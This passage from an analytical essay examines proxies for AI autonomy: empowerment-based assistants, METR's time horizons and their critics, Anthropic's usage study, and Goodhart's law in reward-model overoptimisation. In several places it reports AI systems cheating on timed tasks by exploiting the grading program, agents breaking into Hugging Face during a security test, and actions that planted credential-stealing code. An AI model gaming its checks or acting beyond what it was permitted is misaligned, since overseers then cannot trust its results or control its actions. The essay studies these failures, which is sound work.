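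They then tested the stand-in with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each player had a software copilot that could override their inputs. The copilot was trained with rewards for successful landings, but it wasn't given the landing site's location and had only the player's last 20 inputs to go on. Everyone played 50 rounds with a copilot trained with the empowerment term in its reward and 50 with one trained without it, and they weren't told how the two differed. Because practice could have favored whichever copilot came second, the team balanced the order across players.

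Players landed successfully in 17% of rounds with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the empowering one, a highly significant difference. They also agreed more strongly that the empowering copilot made parts of the task easier. The question closest to autonomy was whether they had enough control over the lander's movement. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average answer was 4.7 with the empowering copilot and 3.6 with the ordinary one. The p-value was 0.025, but it rose to 0.175 after correction for the seven such questions asked.

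The study is good evidence that the method helped people land, but only suggestive evidence that it gave them a sense of control. Twenty players may have been too few to show the second effect. But the players' comments suggest a tradeoff, in which the empowering copilot made the craft slower and steadier but left them with less control over the sideways thrusters. The person and the copilot were also flying the same lander, so the variance in its final positions measured what the two could do together and couldn't isolate the person's share.

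The team tried values of c up to 10 with simulated players and found that 0.001 worked best. When c was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Hovering scores well under the formula because a spacecraft in mid-air can still go almost anywhere, unlike one on the ground. This is the clearest degenerate optimum for empowerment, since the player wants to land and landing removes those options.

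### Other people in the room

Du and colleagues studied one assistant and one person. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025; later retitled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*) adds a bystander. In its grid worlds, a simulated user and a simulated bystander each earn a reward for reaching a goal. The two aren't competing, and in the main examples they can stand on the same goal at once. The assistant is trained by reinforcement learning to raise the user's empowerment, and it has no information about either person's goal.

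In the main example, the user starts in a corner behind some boxes, and the bystander has to pass through a narrow hallway. The assistant learned to free the user by pushing a box into the hallway, which shut the bystander in, and it never pulled the box back. The user would have been just as well off if the assistant had stepped aside without pushing anything. But the objective didn't include the bystander's options, so the assistant received no penalty for blocking the hallway.

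Yang and colleagues found the same effect in three other worlds. In one, the assistant could push boxes but not pull them, and it helped the user less while harming the bystander about as much. In another, it had no body and could move any box. In the last, it could also freeze the bystander for four steps at a time, and it did so increasingly as training went on. The assistant harmed the bystander under all four objectives they tested, including the variance used in *AvE* and a simple count of reachable states.

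Yang and colleagues generated 110 versions of the hallway layout by moving the key and the goal, to see how much the result depended on the goals. The bystander lost empowerment in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway and kept the assistant from pushing the box across. The result therefore doesn't depend on a particular choice of goals, but 106 out of 110 is not an estimate of how often empowering assistants would harm bystanders in general, because the team designed the walls, boxes and starting positions by hand and kept them the same in every version. They also say that the effect needs a bottleneck and doesn't occur in every layout.

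They also give a mathematical condition for harm. The bystander ends up worse off if an assistant makes enough extra choices that each reduce the bystander's empowerment by at least some minimum amount, and the total loss exceeds any gains the bystander makes elsewhere. This is correct, but it does little more than add up losses and gains, because it takes the harmful choices as given. Predicting from a layout whether an assistant will learn to make those choices is harder.

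An obvious fix is *joint empowerment*, in which the assistant maximises the sum of the two people's scores. In the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost out, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the other 48%. The bystander's reward also rose, but the user's reward was significantly lower than with an assistant that served the user alone.

Whether that is a failure depends on what the assistant is for. A hospital might accept slightly slower help for a nurse if it keeps the corridor open for patients. Yang and colleagues leave open whose interests the assistant should serve. Information theory can't answer that question, but using the sum already implies an answer, because it values one bit for the user the same as one bit for the bystander. Yang and colleagues also doubt that the method would extend to a crowd, since the assistant would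 have to know what every person in it can do.

### What a count of reachable states omits

The formula for empowerment doesn't depend on whether a person wants the states it counts. A room with eight doors to empty cupboards gives more bits of empowerment than a room with one door that leads home. The example of the hovering lander shows the same fault. One could weight each state by its value to the person, but the assistant would then need to know what the person values, and the method was attractive because it didn't require that knowledge.

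Empowerment also doesn't depend on whether the person understands the options. A panel of 1,000 unlabelled buttons, each of which reliably opens a different door, gives whoever stands in front of it about 10 bits of empowerment, because the calculation uses the real connection between buttons and doors, not the person's beliefs about it. Some versions of the measure count what the agent can later sense instead of the state of the world, which at least excludes effects that the agent could never notice. But a person can see which door opened without having known beforehand which button would open it.

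The measure also fits awkwardly with the idea of choosing. Yang and colleagues' assistant didn't know how the user would act, so they computed the score as if the user acted at random. They describe the result as a lower bound on the user's actual influence, the mutual information between what the user does and what follows. It is a lower bound on the maximum of that mutual information, but not on its actual value. Someone who has made up their mind takes the same action every time they are in a given situation, so their actions have zero entropy and can't share any information with the outcome. Their actual influence is therefore measured as zero, while someone who acts at random can score high.

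Taking the maximum avoids this absurdity by leaving out the person's decisions. The result then depends only on the room and the person's abilities, so an assistant that rearranges the room to add exits gets the same credit whether the person asked for them or objected.

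## The view that autonomy is the length of work done without help

A company deciding whether to give a job to an AI agent needs to know how much work it can hand over before a person has to step in. Empowerment is measured in bits, which are of little use for this decision. The case for measuring autonomy in hours or dollars is that managers, regulators and investors already plan in those units. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by an employee of METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, argues that human working time is the most useful way to make test results intuitive.

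METR's chart of AI progress uses this unit. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, Wall Street investors study the chart closely, and OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for the highest score.

On this view, it doesn't matter where an agent's goals come from. An agent that works through a twelve-hour task set by somebody else counts as highly autonomous.

### Ability, permission and overstepping

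People usually measure a system's ability to work alone by testing it, but its permission to do so depends on its users and on the product. A programming agent can be excellent and still have to ask before running each command. Systems also sometimes do things that nobody permitted. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download.

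METR's time horizon measures ability, while Anthropic's study of how people use its agents is mostly about permission. Neither counts actions taken without permission, although METR has to deal with some when a system cheats on a test.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI system's *time horizon* as the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

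1. Collect self-contained tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed. Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.
2. Pay skilled people to do each task as fast as they can, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people succeed, one in 2 hours and the other in 8, the task counts as √(2 × 8) = 4 hours long.
3. Give the AI system the same instructions and let it attempt each task six times.
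4. Fit a logistic curve, which relates the probability of success, p, to the human time, t: log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t. A higher α means a more able system, and a higher β means that success falls faster as tasks get longer.
5. Find the time at which the curve passes through 50%. There the left side is zero, so t = 2^(α/β).

Suppose that α is 6, β is 1 and t is in minutes.

| Human time | Predicted success |
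|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 88% |
| 32 minutes | 73% |
| 64 minutes | 50% |
| 128 minutes | 27% |
| 256 minutes | 12% |

One system has a 50% horizon of 64 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes. Another, with α = 3 and β = 0.5, has the same 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon is only about 9 minutes. Someone who needs reliable work would much prefer the first system, but the 50% horizon doesn't distinguish the two.

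METR says the hours in a time horizon describe how difficult a task is for a person, not how long an agent can work by itself, although people often read them that way. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour problems also do not make a thousand-hour task, since they could be shared among a thousand workers.

A model may always succeed on some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and always fail on others. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who knew which tasks were in the first group could delegate them safely, but the horizon doesn't identify them.

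### Disputes over the human times

The whole calculation depends on the human times, and Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that they are too weak to support it. METR's staff recruited the engineers mainly through their own professional networks. For the main set of tasks, the original study used 286 successful attempts at 97 tasks, or about three per task. It also paid people by the hour, so anyone who worked slowly earned more.

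METR also paid bonuses for speed, which weakens the objection about pay. By Witkin's own account, the fastest person on a task received a bonus equal to the hourly rate multiplied by the average time everyone took. If the average was four hours, the bonus was four hours' pay. That is a strong incentive for anyone with a chance of being fastest, though not for the others. Counting only successful attempts could also make the recorded times too short, because if slower people tend to give up on a hard task, its time comes from the faster ones.

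If such errors doubled every human time, a 12-hour horizon should be 6 hours, but the horizon would still double just as often. If the errors were proportionally larger for longer tasks, they would distort the trend as well. Three people per task, all from one network, are too few to rule that out.

METR thinks its times are probably too long, because the people it hires know nothing about the project beforehand. A two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or freelancer two hours, and somebody who already knew the code would often finish sooner.

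Witkin also thinks the systems may have seen some of the answers in training. He identified 35 of the 46 families of related tasks in the main set. Eleven of those had public solutions, and in another ten the tasks themselves were public. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus, who is also a critic, praises the care taken with the collection and credits METR with keeping most of the problems unpublished. Witkin's count suggests the protection was less complete than that, but it is a count of families, so it doesn't show how many successes came from memory.

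Another complaint is that the tasks are too tidy. METR's original paper scored the longer tasks for "messiness", using 16 features that make real work harder than a test. Witkin points out that no system passed more than 30% of the messier half, and he thinks this should have been the headline result. The systems in that paper came out no later than March 2025, so the 30% is well out of date. But METR still reports that agents do worse on messy tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

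Marcus disputes that human time measures difficulty at all. This can be checked by comparing how long each task takes people with how many AI systems fail it, which indicates how difficult the task is for AI.

### Equal multipliers that are not equal

Nguyen and Fithian (2026) made that check in October in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They report that 29% of the human times did not come from timed attempts. METR used an expert's value for those tasks because it had too few valid successes, or none.

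METR's curve treats each doubling of human time as the same increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂ t with a curve, f, shared by all the systems, which could be steep in some places and flat in others. Their fuller version also gives each task its own difficulty, centred on f, as exam designers do when they estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students together. It allows for similarities between tasks in the same family and between repeated attempts. Repeated attempts were very alike. When one system attempted the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent.

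Overall, human time predicted difficulty well on these tasks, which answers much of Marcus's objection for software. But f is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is barely harder for an AI system than one that takes 3.

The same multiplier in task length can represent different increases in difficulty. On METR's chart, going from 3 minutes to 30 covers the same distance as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold increases. But if each doubling of human time added 0.2 units of difficulty below 30 minutes and 1 unit above (these numbers are invented), the second increase would add five times as much difficulty as the first.

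- A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings.
- From 30 minutes to 5 hours, a system has to cope with 3.3 more units of difficulty.
- From 3 minutes to 30, it needs only 0.7.

The second improvement is a fifth the size of the first, but they look the same on the chart. So a model that moved from 4 minutes to 15 may have improved very little.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves by fitting them on some families of tasks and predicting the results on the others. Judging by the point estimates, both versions did better than the best of METR's methods on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of between 2 and 15 minutes, and for some of these the new estimate fell outside METR's original margin of error. Current systems have much longer horizons, so the correction matters more for the history of the trend than for the latest models.

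They don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially. When they plotted each system's estimated ability, α, on a suitable scale without reference to hours, the result was almost identical to METR's chart, and closer to it than their own corrected horizons were. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of growing ability on these tasks, but the hours on its axis, which made the chart attractive, are less reliable.

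The method may fit other kinds of work less well. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that the time a task takes humans was a poor predictor of success on tasks about understanding videos, and a 2026 study that found the same across a wide range of economically useful tasks. Nobody knows whether the curve stays straight for tasks longer than the present ones.

### Running out of long tasks

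Fitting a logistic curve requires failures as well as successes, so once a system passes nearly all the longest tasks, little in the data limits how far to the right the curve can go. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how this happened with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. METR's estimate was about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy", and his colleague Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

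METR had already enlarged the suite once. When it announced the larger version in January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of the 33 systems it had measured before, and most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. That is reassuring about systems in the middle of the range, but enlarging the suite did not make measurements at the top of the range reliable. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the enlarged suite nearly saturated, and since May METR has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

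Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000, so four attempts would cost $32,000. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take on such a job, because it would mean weeks away from their ordinary work.

Cheating makes the problem worse. Some systems pass a task by exploiting the program that marks it. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find such runs, then people review them and decide whether to change the score. In June 2026, METR's figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating. The last two are far above the 16-hour limit. Presumably the cheating affected many of the longest tasks, where clear failures matter most for fitting the curve.

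The choice among these figures depends on what one wants to know, so no statistical method can settle it. A system that tricks the marking program has not done the task, so an employer who wants to delegate that task should count the run as a failure. The same run may still be evidence of considerable skill, and it is also a minor example of a system doing something nobody permitted. Publishing the cheating rate next to the horizon would be more informative than combining them into a single number of hours.

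METR released a new version of the chart on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to figures from The Information, cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

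At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled a little less than twice a year, so it grew less than fourfold annually. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the older trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours at the end of 2026, or about half a working week.

### Work without an answer key

The same update reported weaker results on tasks that call for judgment. In one, AI systems had to design new tests for AI, which METR's researchers scored. Press accounts differ on whether any of the designs was useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff found none useful. In another task, the systems rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed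 the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

A likely reason for the gap is how developers train these systems. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and METR's original suite contains only work that a program can check. METR therefore measures the horizon on the kind of work where progress has probably been fastest.

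OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses internal records to estimate how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents still failed more than half the time on tasks of two to four hours, while METR's chart put the best systems at about a working week. The kind of work also made a large difference. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. That 54-point gap is much larger than the 11-point gap between the two task lengths in October, so a manager at OpenAI would learn more from the kind of task than from its length.

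*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, argues from data like these that METR's chart overstates what AI can do in practice, badly and by a growing margin. Naam relies on the 80% horizon, which he finds has grown much more slowly at OpenAI than extrapolations from METR's chart predict.

A rough calculation from OpenAI's table fits this, using 3 and 6 hours as typical lengths for the two rows and a logistic curve through the two points for each month. The 50% horizon rises from about 54 minutes in March to 2 hours and 20 minutes in October, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 17. The curve has become flatter, so agents now manage more of the long tasks without becoming much more dependable on the short ones. Two points per month are very little data, and the 80% figures lie far outside their range, but the calculation shows how the same results can support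 claims of both fast and slow progress.

METR says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of a professional's ordinary work, because that work depends on context and other people, and a program can't score it. Naam accepts that METR understands this gap and is trying to close it, so calling the chart wrong goes too far. His criticism applies more strongly to forecasters who extend the chart's line and read the result as a prediction about jobs.

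METR has also tried a measure in dollars, which gives credit for partial progress. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains the *expenditure horizon* as the budget at which an AI agent and a human expert achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the human below that budget and worse value above it. The costs include computing power for experiments as well as labour.

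METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a recent record in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two in 82 steps since May 2024. METR estimated that each further 1% reduction took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 achieved an improvement of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At METR's estimate of the human cost, $10,000 of human work would yield an improvement of about 4%, so the agents were competitive only for small improvements.

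This comes closer than a time horizon to what an employer would want to know, but METR stresses that its figure of 16 hours for human work is very uncertain. It derived the figure from interviews with two contributors and from estimates by an AI model. If people need only half as long, the expenditure horizons shrink. The speedrun is also only one task, and by that stage easy improvements were presumably scarce for everyone.

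### How much autonomy people grant

All these figures describe what agents can do when allowed to. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines how much autonomy people give them. It draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and from customers' own agents built on Anthropic's models.

The main measure for Claude Code is the length of a *turn*, the time from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in early autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell back somewhat.

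Anthropic points out that the length of turns rose smoothly, with no jumps when new models came out. If ability alone determined it, each release should have produced a jump. This is fair evidence that trust, more ambitious projects and improvements to the product played a part.

It is weaker evidence for the further claim that people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle. Anthropic supports this claim by contrasting METR's horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with a 99.9th percentile of about 42 minutes, although it warns that the two are not directly comparable. They aren't, because METR's horizon is measured in human working time and the 42 minutes in the agent's. If an agent works five times as fast as a person, 42 minutes of its time corresponds to three and a half hours of human work, and most of the gap disappears. METR's horizon also requires only a 50%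 chance of success, which is a low standard for leaving an agent unsupervised.

Turn length is an odd proxy for autonomy in other ways, some of which Anthropic acknowledges. A model seems less autonomous if it finishes the same work faster, and more autonomous if it gets stuck, at least until someone stops it. 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much.

Claude Code asks for approval before each action unless the user switches this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Experienced users therefore grant more autonomy when it is measured by how often they switch off approval, but seem to grant less when it is measured by how often they interrupt.

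Anthropic's explanation is that people stop checking each step and instead watch the work as a whole, intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The comparison is also between people at different stages, and those who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay, so they may have been more trusting from the start.

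Claude Code also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Asking a good question at the right moment shortens an agent's turns but probably makes it safer to leave unsupervised.

Anthropic can see individual actions by its customers' agents but not whole sessions, so it can't measure turn length for them. Instead, it had Claude score nearly a million actions, each read in context, for autonomy on a scale from 1 (following explicit instructions) to 10 (operating independently). Anthropic gave Claude no fixed criteria for each level, and treats the scores as useful for comparing actions but not as precise measurements. Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data, but they checked the method on internal data where they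 could. They found that Claude sometimes marked actions as having human involvement when there was none.

The scores also don't show whether anyone had permitted the action. Routine checks on whether a computer system was still running averaged 8.0 for autonomy, and so did a group of actions that planted hidden code to steal passwords to other services. Anthropic believes many of the actions in that second group were security tests that somebody had ordered.

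## Whether a proxy still tracks its target once it is optimised

Researchers who favour formulas, such as Multi-Scale Path Divergence, and those who favour trained judges, as in ASAL, use their measures as objectives. Lehman and Stanley expect any objective of this kind to fail once the goal is ambitious enough, so they select for novelty instead.

Their argument is mostly about the route to a goal. In the maze experiment, closeness to the goal was a good measure at its maximum, since a robot at zero distance had solved the maze, but pursuing it led robots into dead ends along the way. Goodhart's law describes a different failure, in which the search finds a system that scores very high but lacks the property the score is meant to measure. A better formula can prevent that failure, but it can't guarantee that the steps on the way to a good system will also score well.

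### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal.

*Regressional* failure comes from noise. A very high score usually reflects both a high value of the construct and an error in its favour, so the top scorer's true value tends to be lower than its score. In Flow-Lenia, the random numbers matter about as much as the rule, so running thousands of rules once each and keeping the one with the highest complexity score would partly select for lucky random numbers.

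*Extremal* failure happens when selection reaches cases where the old relationship between the proxy and its target no longer holds. The proxy may be a simplification that was accurate enough for ordinary cases, or the relationship may change beyond some point. Compressed length, for example, rises with structure only up to a point, and then rises with disorder.

*Causal* failure requires somebody to intervene, not just to choose among existing systems. Agents that can handle bigger jobs probably take longer turns in Claude Code, but a developer could double the length of every turn by making the agent slower. This would raise the measure of autonomy without making the agent more autonomous.

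*Adversarial* failure involves another agent with its own goals. Sometimes the person using the measure creates that agent's incentive, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect, after a possibly apocryphal story about people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. An AI system that tricks the marking program on a timed task is an example, if its training rewarded it for passing such tests.

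*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be useful and that Goodhart's original law doesn't seem to be about regressional error. The second objection is fair, because noise inflates the winner's score but doesn't necessarily make selection harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional and extremal failure to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and considers extremal failure harder to anticipate.

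### How the error decides the outcome

The mathematical work starts from a simple model, M = G + ξ. M is the proxy, G is the goal (the true amount of the construct) and ξ is the error. Suppose that G and ξ are independent, and that both follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected goal of a candidate that scores m:

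E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ))

If the two variances are equal, the expected goal is m/2. Here is what happens when both variances are 1 and a search keeps the candidate with the highest proxy score:

| Candidates | Winner's average score | Winner's average goal | Best goal among the candidates, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

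The score overstates the winner's quality by a factor of two, and the search usually misses the best candidate. But more selection always helps, and examining 1,000 candidates still gives a much better result than examining 10.

This changes if the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose half the candidates have a goal value of 1 and half have 0, and the search keeps every candidate that scores above some threshold. The table compares a normal error with variance 1 to an error that exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for any x above 1.

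| Score required | Average goal, normal error | Average goal, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 10 | above 0.999 | 0.58 |
| 100 | practically 1 | 0.51 |

To score 100, a good candidate needs an error of 99 and a bad one needs an error of 100. If the error is heavy-tailed, these two errors are almost equally likely, so the highest scores give almost no information about the goal. If it is normally distributed, an error of 99 is vastly more likely than one of 100.

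El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse the case where the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, the kind of heavy tail in the table. As selection tightens, the expected goal rises, falls sharply and ends at the average for unselected candidates. They derive a rough limit on how selective one can safely be:

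- If proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.9, keep about the top half.
- If the correlation is 0.99, keep no less than the top 14%.
- To keep only the top 1%, the correlation has to be about 0.99995.

These alarming limits depend on the model. When the goal and the error both have heavy tails and the goal's is heavier, the proxy gets better as selection tightens. In one example where the error had the heavier tail, harm began only when the search kept about one candidate in four million.

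The model also fits complexity scores rather poorly. Many of them have a maximum, so a search can't keep raising the threshold. More importantly, the error depends on the goal. For example, a rule that copies every cell gets a large error on the joint compression score precisely because nothing happens in it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the error has a heavier tail for worse candidates, selection can lower the expected goal without limit, even when the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal.

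Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and define four outcomes as the required score rises:

- *No Goodhart effect.* The score remains informative and the goal goes to its maximum.
- *Benign.* The correlation among the selected candidates shrinks to zero, but the goal still goes to its maximum.
- *Weak.* The expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
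- *Strong.* The expected goal falls to its minimum.

The older paper used "strong" for any negative correlation among the top candidates. The heavy-tailed example in the table, where the average goal drops from 0.89 towards 0.5, would be strong by that definition but weak by the newer one.

For normal variables, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that the expected goal is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

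where a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance. They prove that the outcome is benign whenever a is larger than b. A small calculation shows what this condition rules out. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −0.5/2, so a candidate's expected goal is −m/4 and a higher score means a worse system. Dependence between normal variables is therefore harmless only if the errors vary less than the goal does, or at least don't fall too steeply as the goal rises.

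In their other case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when the goal is small, and the outcome is strong. A lighter tail makes it worse. The expected goal shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where b is now the exponent of the error's tail, so doubling the required score m divides the goal by 4 if b is 3 and by 8 if b is 4. Whether the usual advice to worry most about the heaviest tails holds therefore depends on how the error and the goal are related. But this is one constructed example, and Majka and El-Mhamdi did not analyse dependent cases in which the goal itself has a heavy tail.

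### What searches have actually done

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of computer evolution that surprised researchers. In 1994, Karl Sims wanted his simulated creatures to evolve to walk, so he rewarded them for their average speed over ten seconds. He got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty software, had to fix a sorting program. Its repair made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because the tests only checked whether the output was in order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched some stored files. One candidate deleted the files, which gave it and all its competitors perfect scores.

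Experimenters often corrected the score and continued. Sims let each creature fall before he started measuring, and eventually got many realistic ways of moving. Others needed several attempts. To get jumping creatures, Krcah rewarded the height of their centre of gravity, which sometimes produced motionless towers. He then rewarded the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, and this produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole, which toppled and swung its foot into the air. In a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon, the winning design had every atom at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their model, got another impossible design and ended the collaboration.

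These stories show that such failures happen and take many forms, but not how common they are. The organisers chose them from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so experiments in which the score worked as planned were unlikely to be included. Lehman and Stanley, who advocate novelty search, are co-authors. Still, the collection describes a mismatch between the intended and actual target as probably the most common surprise in the field.

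Gao and colleagues measured the effect systematically. Developers often train chatbots with a *reward model*, a network trained on people's choices to predict which of two answers they will prefer. The chatbot then learns to produce answers that score well on it. To avoid paying for huge numbers of human judgments, the team used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised answers to score well on the smaller models and checked the results against the gold model.

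They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original one. The gold score followed these curves:

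- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which puts the peak higher and further out. Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in α mainly to regressional failure and β mainly to extremal failure. They didn't expect adversarial failure, because they thought the GPT-3 models they used were too weak for it.

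Those models are now several generations old, but later work has found the same pattern with other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences as the reference. Correcting for a bias towards long answers did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

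Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also account for the amount of data. With M comparisons to learn from and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, log M or K. Once K exceeds log M, allowing a larger divergence brings no further gain. More data helps very slowly. Doubling the gain requires log M to be four times as large, so, ignoring constants, a team with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion. The formula closely fitted their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The theory assumes independent, normally distributed rewards, so it doesn't cover the worst cases of El-Mhamdi and Hoang.

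Nobody yet knows how often heavy-tailed error occurs in practice. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They warn that future rewards may have heavy-tailed error, since heavy tails are common in the world.

In all these experiments, another AI model supplied the reference score. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. For a construct like open-endedness, that gap is probably the larger problem.

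### Where the degenerate optima belong

Most of the degenerate optima in complexity science and artificial life are extremal.

| Proxy | Degenerate optimum | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed length | Noise | Extremal, because length tracks structure only up to a point |
| Joint compression | Rules that copy every cell | Extremal, because perfect persistence means that nothing happens |
| Statistical complexity, Ω | Long cycles | Extremal, because the score keeps growing when the behaviour gets no richer |
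| Causal emergence | Descriptions that never change | Extremal, because a system without events is the easiest to predict |
| Integrated information (Φ) | Huge grids of simple gates | Extremal, because size alone raises the score |
| Sudden jumps in test scores | A lucky training run | Regressional, because chance can look like an effect of scale |
| Novelty in MODES | Very high mutation rates | Causal, because mutation adds survivors without adaptation |
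| Prediction error as novelty | A noisy TV | Causal, because the agent can create surprise with nothing to learn |
| Self-prediction | Clocks | Extremal, because the most predictable systems ignore their surroundings |
| Empowerment of a player | A lander that hovers | Extremal, because options keep counting when it is time to use one |
| Empowerment of a user | A disempowered bystander | Extremal in a broad sense, because the score omits a relevant person |
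| Time horizon | Cheating on timed tasks | Adversarial, because the system works on the marking program instead of the task |

Some of these labels are debatable, and Manheim and Garrabrant note that the mechanisms often occur together. Extremal failures may also be the most common type here partly because critics tend to test a formula by asking what would maximise it.

One advantage of a formula is that people can work out by hand what it rewards. They can show, for example, that long cycles score well on statistical complexity. No comparable calculation shows which images maximise a score based on CLIP, so someone has to run the search and look at the results, and may not recognise the fault.

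### What the remedies can fix

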